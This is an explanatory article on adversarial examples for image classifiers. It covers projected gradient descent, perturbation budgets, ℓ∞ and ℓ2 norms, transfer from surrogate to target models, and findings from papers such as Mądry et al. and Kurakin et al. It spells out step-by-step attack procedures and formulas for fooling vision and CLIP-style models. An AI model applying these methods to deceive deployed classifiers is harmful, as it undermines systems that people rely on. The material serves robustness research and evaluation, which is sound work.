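# Projected gradient descent attacks: how the size limit on a perturbation affects transfer to other models

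## Adversarial inputs, perturbation budgets and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker chose in advance. Most research on adversarial examples uses images. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers for the red, green and blue levels of each pixel, and an image classifier turns that list into a score for each class it knows, such as cat or bus. The attacker changes some of these numbers. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, written δ, and the maximum size allowed for δ is the perturbation budget, written ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find a δ that works. It takes many small steps that raise the model's error, and whenever a step goes too far, it moves the image back within the budget.

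Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool, but they can build the altered image on a model they do have and hope that it fools both. If it does, researchers call this transfer. There are plausible arguments for transfer becoming either more or less common when the budget is large or when there is no budget.

### Early work

Evasion attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

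In 2013, two groups with different aims both used the gradient. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input is a list of slopes, one per input number, each giving the rate at which the output changes when that number increases slightly. Anyone who has the slopes can tell which numbers to change and in which direction.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who worked in computer security, attacked detectors that classify PDF files as legitimate or malicious by counting keywords. They searched for the file that the detector would rate as most legitimate within a maximum distance from the original. They measured distance as the number of added keywords, because removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF. Against a linear detector, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.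 The attack worked nearly as well when they replaced the detector's gradients with those of a stand-in they had trained on only 100 files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network f give an image x a chosen label l, while every one of the image's m values stayed between 0 and 1:

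minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see visible changes to the background or the object when they altered images to make a network misclassify them, but the changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065, which is under two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file. Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples. Some of the images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, and more of them did so when the researchers enlarged the perturbations.

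Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. PGD instead searches for the most effective perturbation within a fixed size limit, as Biggio and colleagues did. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible, since an attacker working within a limit has every reason to use all of it.

Both of these searches took many steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step can be enough:

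x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the cost, which is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the cost. This is called the fast gradient sign method.

They explain why such a crude step works using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n, where m is now the average size of a weight. No pixel value moves by more than ε however large the image is, but the effect on the output grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, moving each value by one brightness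 level (1/255) moves the output by about 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim directly and found that an image and its one-step adversarial version lay in different linear regions (zones of input space in which the network acts as a single linear function). The network was also more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack still works, but why it works is less certain than the 2014 account suggested.

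### How large is a perturbation?

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, and they write budgets as fractions. A budget of 16/255, about 0.063, equals 16 steps on the original scale.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image had only four values, (100, 150, 200, 50), and an attacker changed them to (103, 150, 196, 50), the perturbation δ would be (3, 0, −4, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm would be 4 and its ℓ2 norm would be √(9 + 16) = 5. On the 0 to 1 scale, these are 4/255 and 5/255, or about 0.016 and 0.020. If the attacker instead changed all four values by 4, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 4, but the ℓ2 norm would be 8.

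The gap is much wider in a full-sized image. With ε = 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of a 224 by 224 image can have any ℓ2 length from zero up to about 24.3, depending on how many values are at the limit. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) argues that researchers who fix only the ℓ∞ size can seem to have improved transfer when they have just made the changes to the images more visible.

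### Why have a budget

A perturbation budget is a proxy for requiring that the altered image look the same to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that because an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. More generally, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within distance ε of the original and that the model gets wrong, on the assumption that so small a change does not alter the true class. Without such a condition, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be correct.

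The amount of change a person tolerates depends on the images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes altered images as similar to the originals at 8/255. At 16/255 some look partly modified, and at 32/255 the changes are obvious and often alter what the picture shows. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the usual dataset for testing transfer, a limit of 16/255 is common. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it to benchmark more than a hundred attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

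When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack is bounded if its budget ε is less than 1. At ε = 1 it is unbounded, because no valid pixel value can change by more than 1. An adversarial patch covers only one region of the image, often with no limit on the values inside it. Some researchers also impose shape constraints, which might require a perturbation to be smooth or to stay effective after the image is rotated or rescaled, but do not limit its size.

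Budgets also make attacks comparable. An attack that fools a model on 90% of images at 4/255 is stronger than one that needs 16/255 to do the same, but the two would look equal if their limits went unreported. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack with no limit should always reach 100% success on the model it targets, if only by turning the input into a real member of another class, and that a lower rate indicates a mistake in applying the attack. They therefore advise researchers to report how far such an attack had to move the image. This reasoning doesn't extend to other models, where success isn't guaranteed and the rate is still informative.

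A limit on perturbation size is an imperfect stand-in for human judgements of similarity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses ℓ2 and ℓ∞, acknowledges that no distance metric matches those judgements perfectly. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models trained to resist attack, treats resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. The choice of a single ε is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) re-ranked defended models at values of ε other than the usual one, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

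### Surrogates, targets and the counting of success

The attacker builds the attack using the gradients of one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on a different model, the target. Strictly, an attack transfers only if it succeeds on a target that was not used to build it. An attacker with white-box access to a model has its weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access has neither the weights nor the gradients, though some can send the model inputs and see its scores or labels. A transfer attack can be built without querying the target, so the target's owner may have no warning of it.

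Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, a targeted attack one particular output. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a Python library, writes the untargeted goal as

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and l_b ≤ x + δ ≤ l_u

where L is the model's error on the true label y. The targeted version minimises the error on the attacker's label instead. The two limits do separate jobs: the first is the budget, and the second keeps every pixel value valid. An unbounded attack drops the budget and keeps the valid range. Targeted success is harder to get, since any image that produces the attacker's chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success, while the reverse seldom holds. With a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, the chosen output can be a whole sentence.

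The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, but papers differ in which inputs they count. Wang and colleagues divide by all the altered images. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide only by those that fooled the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and 500 of them fool the surrogate. Of those 500, 200 also fool the target, and 50 of the other images fool only the target. Wang and colleagues would report a success rate of 25% (250 of 1,000), and Gu and colleagues 40% (200 of 500). The two rates are equal when every altered image fools the surrogate, as should happen with an unbounded attack.

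Two things can inflate the success rate of an untargeted attack. If the target model misclassifies a tenth of clean images, the rate starts near 10% unless the researchers first discard those images. The rate also includes errors that occur only because the perturbation has badly degraded the image, which matters more as the budget grows.

### Does removing the budget help or hurt transfer?

A larger perturbation budget ε might help an attack transfer. Two models trained for the same task plausibly learn similar functions, in which case a direction that raises the surrogate's error will tend to raise the target's error too, only less steeply. If the target's error is roughly linear in its input, with slopes w, a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Doubling δ doubles the change, so any perturbation for which w·δ is positive will fool the target if ε is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues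 reasoned this way, and on their view adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions that different models share. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) adds that an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may be on the correct side of the target's, which runs slightly elsewhere. An image that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence is less sensitive to that difference, and a larger budget lets the attacker move the image further past the surrogate's boundary.

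A larger budget might also hurt transfer. PGD raises the surrogate's error without using the target model. A larger budget gives it more images to search, and it settles on those the surrogate handles badly, whether or not the target does too. Training data does little to determine a model's behaviour on images far from ordinary photographs, so two models that agree on photographs may well disagree on those images. Biggio and colleagues warned in 2013 that when the search ends in a region with almost no training data, the attacker cannot be confident that the result will fool the real classifier. Demontis and colleagues describe a related problem with complex surrogates, whose error surfaces are bumpy. The search can climb a bump that exists only in the surrogate, and the image may then fail even against the same kind of classifier trained on different data. Researchers call this overfitting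 to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that memorises its training examples. If overfitting is the main obstacle to transfer, a small budget helps the attacker by keeping the search close to images on which models agree.

The effect of a larger ε on transfer depends largely on how the attacker uses it. An attacker who lengthens a perturbation without changing its direction can rely on the linear argument. Running PGD again with the larger ε starts a new search, which may find a very different perturbation.

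## How projected gradient descent works with and without a bound

PGD became a standard attack through work on defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to train image classifiers that stay accurate under attack, and they put that aim into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is its loss (its error on image x with correct label y), S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum over δ is the attack, which keeps the model fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters until even the worst perturbation does little harm. If the worst-case loss ends up near zero, no perturbation in S fools the model, but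 this guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attacker's limit passed that value.

An attacker who only wants to fool an existing model needs just the inner maximization and can freely choose S, the set of allowed perturbations. Bounded and unbounded attacks run the same search and differ only in S.

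### One run of the attack

Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical for a deep network, because the loss has many peaks. PGD approximates it by repeatedly taking a small step uphill. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a run has these steps:

1. Add random noise to the original image, with every value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, leaving the model's parameters as they are.
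3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, the step size, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit.
5. If any value is below 0 or above 1, move it back to 0 or 1.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with xᵗ for the image after t rounds:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

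The projection Π covers steps 4 and 5. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. In a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus.

The fast gradient sign method is a single round of PGD with α = ε and no random start. Mądry and colleagues tested both on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8/255, one fast gradient sign step cut its accuracy to 27.5%, and seven rounds of PGD cut it to 1.2%.

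The random start lets an attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 for each of a handful of images, and the final losses for any one image were nearly all the same. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They also found that the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The large angles matter more for transfer, because they show that many unrelated perturbations fool the surrogate about equally well, and PGD may return any of them.

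Step 3 discards the size of each slope, which suits an ℓ∞ limit. Demontis and colleagues show that if the loss were exactly linear, the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit would be ε times the sign of the gradient, and the best one under an ℓ2 limit would be the gradient rescaled to length ε. PGD with an ℓ2 limit therefore usually steps along the rescaled gradient.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the usual sign version of PGD with one that uses raw gradients. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist PGD, at ε = 8/255. With the sign version, 31.7% of pixel values were at the limit after one round and 86.9% after seven. With raw gradients, 59.1% were at the limit after seven rounds, and the attack was slightly weaker, leaving the model 44.54% accurate instead of 43.19%.

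So PGD under a tight bound uses most of its budget. If 86.9% of values are at ±ε, the perturbation has at least 93% of the greatest possible ℓ2 length. A single fast gradient sign step puts nearly every value at the limit, which is one reason it sometimes transfers better than PGD at the same ε. But having more values at the limit doesn't always make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues also tried letting the running total exceed the limit and clipping only the copy that goes into the model. This put only 70.6% of values at the limit but left the model 42.88% accurate, the lowest accuracy of the three.

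### What changes when the bound goes

Projecting a point onto a set means moving it to the nearest point in the set. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo give the formula for the two shapes that matter here. For a box, which has separate limits for each value, the problem splits into one small problem per value, and the answer is to clip each value to its limits. For a ball, the answer is to shorten the vector if it is too long and leave it alone otherwise. Applied to perturbations, these are:

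ℓ∞: δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

ℓ2: δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

The earlier perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) has an ℓ2 norm of 5. An ℓ∞ limit of 3 turns it into (3, 0, −3, 0), changing only the value that exceeded the limit. An ℓ2 limit of 2.5 halves every value, giving (1.5, 0, −2, 0).

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, include this limit in the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value must therefore lie between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε = 16/255, a pixel value of 0.02 can go up by 0.063 but down by only 0.02.

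For an unbounded attack, the projection is only the clip to the pixel range:

x′ᵢ ← min(max(x′ᵢ, 0), 1)

Removing the bound, which in code can be done by setting ε = 1, changes only the allowed set. The gradient, the sign step and the repetition stay the same. With a small ε, each image has its own allowed set, made up of images that look like it. With ε = 1, the set contains every valid image, whatever the original, so the original only determines where the search starts.

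For a patch, the attacker chooses a region and describes it with a mask M, a grid the same shape as the image that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and p holds the patch's pixel values. PGD updates p, and the projection clips p to the range 0 to 1. For a bounded patch, each value of p must also stay within ε of the pixel it covers. Demontis and colleagues describe an equivalent method without a mask, which sets the lower and upper limits of every pixel outside the region to its original value, so that the ordinary projection leaves it unchanged.

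These sets allow very different amounts of change. The table compares them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column gives the most that a perturbation in each set could change the output of a linear model whose weights all have absolute value m.

| Perturbation | Values it can change | Largest change per value | Greatest ℓ2 length | Greatest effect on the linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
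| Whole image, ε = 16/255 | 150,528 | 0.063 | 24.3 | 9,445m |
| 50×50 patch, ε = 16/255 | 7,500 | 0.063 | 5.4 | 471m |
| 50×50 patch, unbounded | 7,500 | 1 | 86.6 | 7,500m |
| Whole image, unbounded | 150,528 | 1 | 388 | 150,528m |

The figures for unbounded perturbations are upper limits. A value can change by 1 only if it starts at 0 or 1, and over a mid-grey area the lengths and effects would be half as large.

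An unbounded 50×50 patch covers 5% of the pixels but can have more than three times the ℓ2 length of a whole-image perturbation at 16/255. A 14×14 patch, 0.4% of the image, can match the whole-image perturbation's length. The last column ranks the whole-image perturbation above the 50×50 patch, because a linear model with equal weights responds to the total of all the changes, and many tiny changes across the image add up to more than large changes in one corner. Real networks aren't linear and don't weight all pixels equally, so the column doesn't predict which attack would win, but it does show that ℓ2 length can mislead when one perturbation is spread out and the other is concentrated.

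### A worked example with four pixels

The effect of ε on transfer is easy to calculate for linear models. Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0.5, and two models each compute a score w·x + b, where a positive score means the right answer. The surrogate has weights (2, −1, 1, 0.5) and b = −0.35. The target has weights (1, −1, −0.5, 1) and b = 0.65. Both give the original image a score of 0.9.

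The attacker lowers the surrogate's score by reducing the pixels with positive weights and raising the pixel with a negative weight. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best perturbation is (−ε, +ε, −ε, −ε).

PGD reaches the edge of the allowed range in several steps. Suppose ε = 0.25, α = 0.1 and the search starts from the original image. The first pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.3, then to 0.2, which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to 0.25. Every later step also ends at 0.25. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so a single fast gradient sign step would have ended at the same point. The two attacks differ only when the gradient changes along the path.

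The perturbation lowers the surrogate's score by ε times the sum of the sizes of its weights:

surrogate: 0.9 − (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 0.9 − 4.5ε

On the target, three of the four pixels have moved in a helpful direction. The third has moved the wrong way, because the target's weight there is negative and the surrogate's is positive:

target: 0.9 − (1 + 1 − 0.5 + 1)ε = 0.9 − 2.5ε

The surrogate misclassifies the image once ε exceeds 0.2, and the target does once ε exceeds 0.36. For any ε between these values, the attack works on the surrogate but fails to transfer. An attacker with access to the target's weights would move the third pixel the other way and need an ε of only about 0.26. With no bound, the pixels go to (0, 1, 0, 0) and the target's score falls to −0.35, so the attack transfers.

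This example favors large budgets, but that depends on the target's weights. In the next table, the attack stays the same while the target's third weight varies, with b adjusted each time so that the original image still scores 0.9.

| Target's third weight | Target's score at ε = 0.2 | Target's score with no bound | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.35 | Wrong answer once ε exceeds 0.36 |
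| −2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Right answer at every ε |
| −4 | 1.10 | 1.40 | Right answer, with a score that rises with ε |

With a third weight of −2, the perturbation lowers the target's score too slowly. The score would reach zero at ε = 0.9, but the pixels reach the end of their valid range at 0.5. With a third weight of −4, the perturbation raises the score through the third pixel by more than it lowers it through the other three, so enlarging it makes the target more confident in the right answer. A larger ε therefore helps the attack only if the target's weights are such that moving the image in the direction set by the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's score overall.

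### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues turn this observation into a formula. Suppose the target's loss is roughly linear near the original image. If an attacker builds a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε on a surrogate, the target's loss rises by

Δ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and φ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. They call cos φ the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The size of the surrogate's gradient doesn't appear, because the attack rescales it.

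In the four-pixel example, the alignment of the original pair is 3 / (2.5 × 1.80), or about 0.67. For a given ℓ2 length, a perturbation built on the surrogate therefore has about two-thirds of the effect of one built on the target. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the ratio is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71.

In the formula ε multiplies the alignment, so when the alignment is zero or negative, no budget is large enough.

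To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers, ranging from linear models to small neural networks, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and targets. When the gradients were better aligned, the perturbation built on the surrogate was more similar to one built on the target, and the transferred attack caused an error rate closer to that of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the main findings also held for a detector of malicious Android apps. These are small models with two classes, so the strength of the relationship may not carry over to large networks.

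The formula also uses gradients measured at the original image and holds only as far from that image as the loss stays roughly linear, which matters a good deal for unbounded attacks. Demontis and colleagues say that this range may include large perturbations if the model is linear or only slightly curved. For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues found that the larger the perturbations PGD produced, the less they correlated with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it. An attacker who reruns PGD at a large ε is therefore using gradients from points where nobody has checked whether the surrogate and the target agree.

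Mądry and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and followed the loss of both copies from the original image to the adversarial one. For ordinary networks, the second copy's loss began to rise soon after the first's. For networks trained to resist attack, it began to rise later and rose more slowly, and the two copies' gradients were less alike. An attacker might still fool the second copy of such a network, but would need a larger perturbation.

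An attack can transfer poorly between two models even when one was adapted from the other. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and DenseCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to detect objects in images. They used PGD at ε = 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. An attack built on DenseCLIP had a 100% success rate against DenseCLIP's object detection but reduced CLIP's score at finding the right caption only from 46.24 to 42.08, which they count as 9% success. An attack built on CLIP had 99.8% success on CLIP and 15.8% on DenseCLIP.

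Attacking both models at once by adding their losses together had only 15.7% success on CLIP, because the gradients often pointed in different directions and DenseCLIP's dominated. Splitting the budget and attacking the models one after the other, with 6/255 for DenseCLIP and then 2/255 for CLIP, gave 78.8% success on DenseCLIP and 99.5% on CLIP. One small perturbation can therefore fool both models, but this isn't transfer, since both models were used to build it. The attacks on a single model didn't find such a perturbation because that model's gradients alone didn't lead to it.

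### Step size and step count

The bound limits how much a pixel value may change, but even without a bound, no value can move more than α × T from its starting point, where α is the step size and T is the number of steps.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. On the digits, a pixel value can move at most 0.4 in total, but it would need to move 0.6 if the random start put it at the wrong edge of the allowed interval. On CIFAR-10, it can move at most 14/255 and might need to move 16/255. Liu and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, which is enough to cross the whole interval.

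Suppose an attacker keeps those ten steps of 2/255 and changes only ε, from 8/255 to 1. No value can move more than 20/255, about 0.078, from where it started, so the attack's effective budget is 20/255 even though it is nominally unbounded. Carlini and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the number of steps needed is proportional to the budget divided by the step size. By that rule, going from 8/255 to 1 takes about 32 times as many steps of the same size. They report that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255, so an unbounded attack with steps that small could need tens of thousands.

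The range of the random starting noise also needs to be chosen carefully. Noise drawn from between −8/255 and 8/255 barely alters a photograph, but noise drawn from between −1 and 1 would obscure it before the first gradient step.

Larger steps can save time, but a sign step moves every value by α even where the slope is almost flat, so a value whose best setting lies between two steps jumps back and forth across that setting. Under a tight bound this often does no harm, since most values end up against the limit and the projection cancels any overshoot. Without a bound, more values probably have their best setting in the middle of the range, so step size should matter more.

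Croce and Hein tested fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, running 1,000 steps at each size, on four models trained to resist attack. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the highest value they could reach. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed interval. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss so far has stopped increasing. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

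Auto-PGD's gain over ordinary PGD was consistent but small. Across the 43 models attacked with the usual loss, average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD. All of those attacks were bounded, and a poor step size could weaken the attack more at ε = 1, where the search region is larger.

In transfer experiments, changing ε while keeping α and T fixed also changes how close the search comes to converging. If transfer stops improving beyond some ε, larger perturbations may not transfer better, or the search may never have reached them.

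### When the loss runs out

Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to label y. Croce and Hein write out its gradient with respect to the image:

∇ₓ L = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓ z_i

The sum runs over every label i other than y, and z_i is the model's raw score for label i before it converts scores into probabilities. When p_y is close to 1, p_y − 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to 0 too.

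In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and the attacker tries to reduce this loss to zero. The gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, which is called loss saturation. With two classes, the factor is about 0.007 once the chosen label's score is 5 ahead of the other, and about 0.00005 at 10 ahead. Taking the sign of the gradient delays the problem, because even a tiny gradient produces a full step. Eventually the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and the image stops changing. Attacks that use the raw gradient slow down much sooner.

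Saturation matters more with a large budget. An unbounded attack may make the surrogate almost certain of the attacker's label while most of the pixel range is still unused, after which further steps barely change the loss. In the four-pixel example, the surrogate failed at ε = 0.2 and the target at 0.36, so an attack that stalled soon after 0.2 would not fool the target, however much budget remained.

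Some losses don't saturate. Demontis and colleagues use the classifier's raw score, which changes at the same rate however confident the model is, because they want images that the surrogate misclassifies as confidently as possible.

An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct label, and the cross-entropy loss has no upper bound as that probability falls. The search stops when it reaches a peak in the loss, or when every value is at a limit and the projection undoes each new step. The gradient can still vanish at the start of the run, when the model is extremely sure of the correct label.

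Croce and Hein tested PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.031. The model's gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD had almost no effect. They then divided all the model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions. This restored the gradient, and PGD measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

### The unbounded attack as a check on the code

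Failures like these are easy to mistake for robustness, and an unbounded run helps to expose them. Every image allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the best achievable loss on the attacked model never falls as ε grows. At ε = 1 the attacker may use any image, including a real photograph of another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect the success rate to rise with ε and eventually reach 100%. They advise researchers to plot the success rate across the full range of ε, and to suspect the attack if the curve dips or levels off below 100%.

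Mądry and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. They used this to criticise a defence paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The defenders had tested only the one-step fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues took the 70% figure as evidence that such tests are unreliable.

When an unbounded run has a success rate below 100%, the likely causes are mostly ordinary. The run may have had too few steps, or the gradient may have vanished. IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a reference page for its HEART testing library, lists two more possible causes, a loss function that doesn't suit the model and code that returns the last image of the run when an earlier one was better. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the original number was too low. They also suggest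 checking that PGD beats a one-step attack.

An attack that always succeeds with unlimited changes passes the test, but it may still perform poorly at a limit of 8/255. The test doesn't apply to patches, even when their pixel values are unlimited. A patch over 5% of a photograph of a cat leaves the other 95% showing a cat, so a success rate below 100% may be due to the model's robustness rather than a weak attack.

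It also doesn't apply to the target in a transfer attack, which can grow more confident in the right answer as ε rises, as the four-pixel example showed. A success rate that falls as ε grows points to a bug if it happens on the surrogate, but it may be a real result on the target. Researchers can tell a bug from a real result only if they report both models' success rates at each budget.

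## The 2016 ImageNet experiments on budget and transfer

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked ImageNet classifiers at several perturbation budgets (ε) and counted successes on both the model that supplied the gradients and other models. The paper is mainly about defending a classifier by training it with adversarial examples, but one short section tests transfer and includes an early measurement of how it changes with ε on full-sized photographs.

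### Four networks and three attacks

The experiments used four networks trained from scratch. Two were Inception v3, a Google image classifier, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The third was an Inception v3 that used ELU instead of the usual ReLU as its activation function (the non-linear function inside each unit). The fourth was Inception v4, a later design.

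Each network served in turn as the surrogate for three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and at ε = 16/255 it took 20 steps of 1/255. The iterative least-likely-class method uses the same number and size of steps but pushes the image towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability.

The experiments altered 1,000 random images for every pair of networks. An image counted only if the surrogate classified the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. The transfer rate was the share of those altered images that the target also got wrong. Any wrong answer counted, even for the least-likely-class attack. The table gives averages over the twelve pairs of different networks at ε = 16/255. The error rates cover all 1,000 images, including the roughly 22% that the networks get wrong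 without any attack.

| Attack | Surrogate's error rate | Transfer rate | Target's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

Transfer rates were highest for the attack that fooled the surrogate least often and lowest for the one that fooled it almost every time. This was true even between the two copies of Inception v3, where attacks built on the first copy transferred to the second at rates of 56%, 46% and 13%, in the order of the table. The rates against Inception v4 were lower, at 47%, 33% and 9%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice for an attacker without access to the target. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular parameters, but did not test this.

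The one-step attack's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks considerably when all images are counted. The transfer rate covers only images that fooled the surrogate, and the one-step attack fooled it less often. If about 22 of every 100 images were misclassified before any attack, the one-step attack newly fooled the surrogate on about 44, and 54% of those, or 24, also fooled the target. The basic iterative method newly fooled the surrogate on 54, and 21 of those also fooled the target. An attacker who alters every available image would therefore notice little difference between the two. The least-likely-class attack is far behind on both measures, fooling both models on about 9 images in 100.

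### What a larger ε bought

Kurakin and colleagues also found that the transfer rate between the two copies of Inception v3 rose with ε for each attack. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the number of images that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. A transfer rate of 56% at 16/255 would therefore correspond to about 47% or lower at 8/255.

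The attacks had little left to gain on the surrogate. With no attack, an ordinary Inception v3 classified 78.3% of images correctly. The iterative least-likely-class attack cut this to 23.3% at 2/255, 5.5% at 4/255, 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255. Under the one-step attack, the model's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% from 2/255 to 32/255. Increases in ε that barely helped on the surrogate still helped on the target, as in the four-pixel example, where the target failed at a larger ε than the surrogate did. Some of the gain may be plain damage to the image, and all of it was measured on one pair of networks with the same architecture.

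### Wrong answers transfer more easily than chosen ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used more varied networks and larger perturbations in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They attacked ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly, so any error came from the attack.

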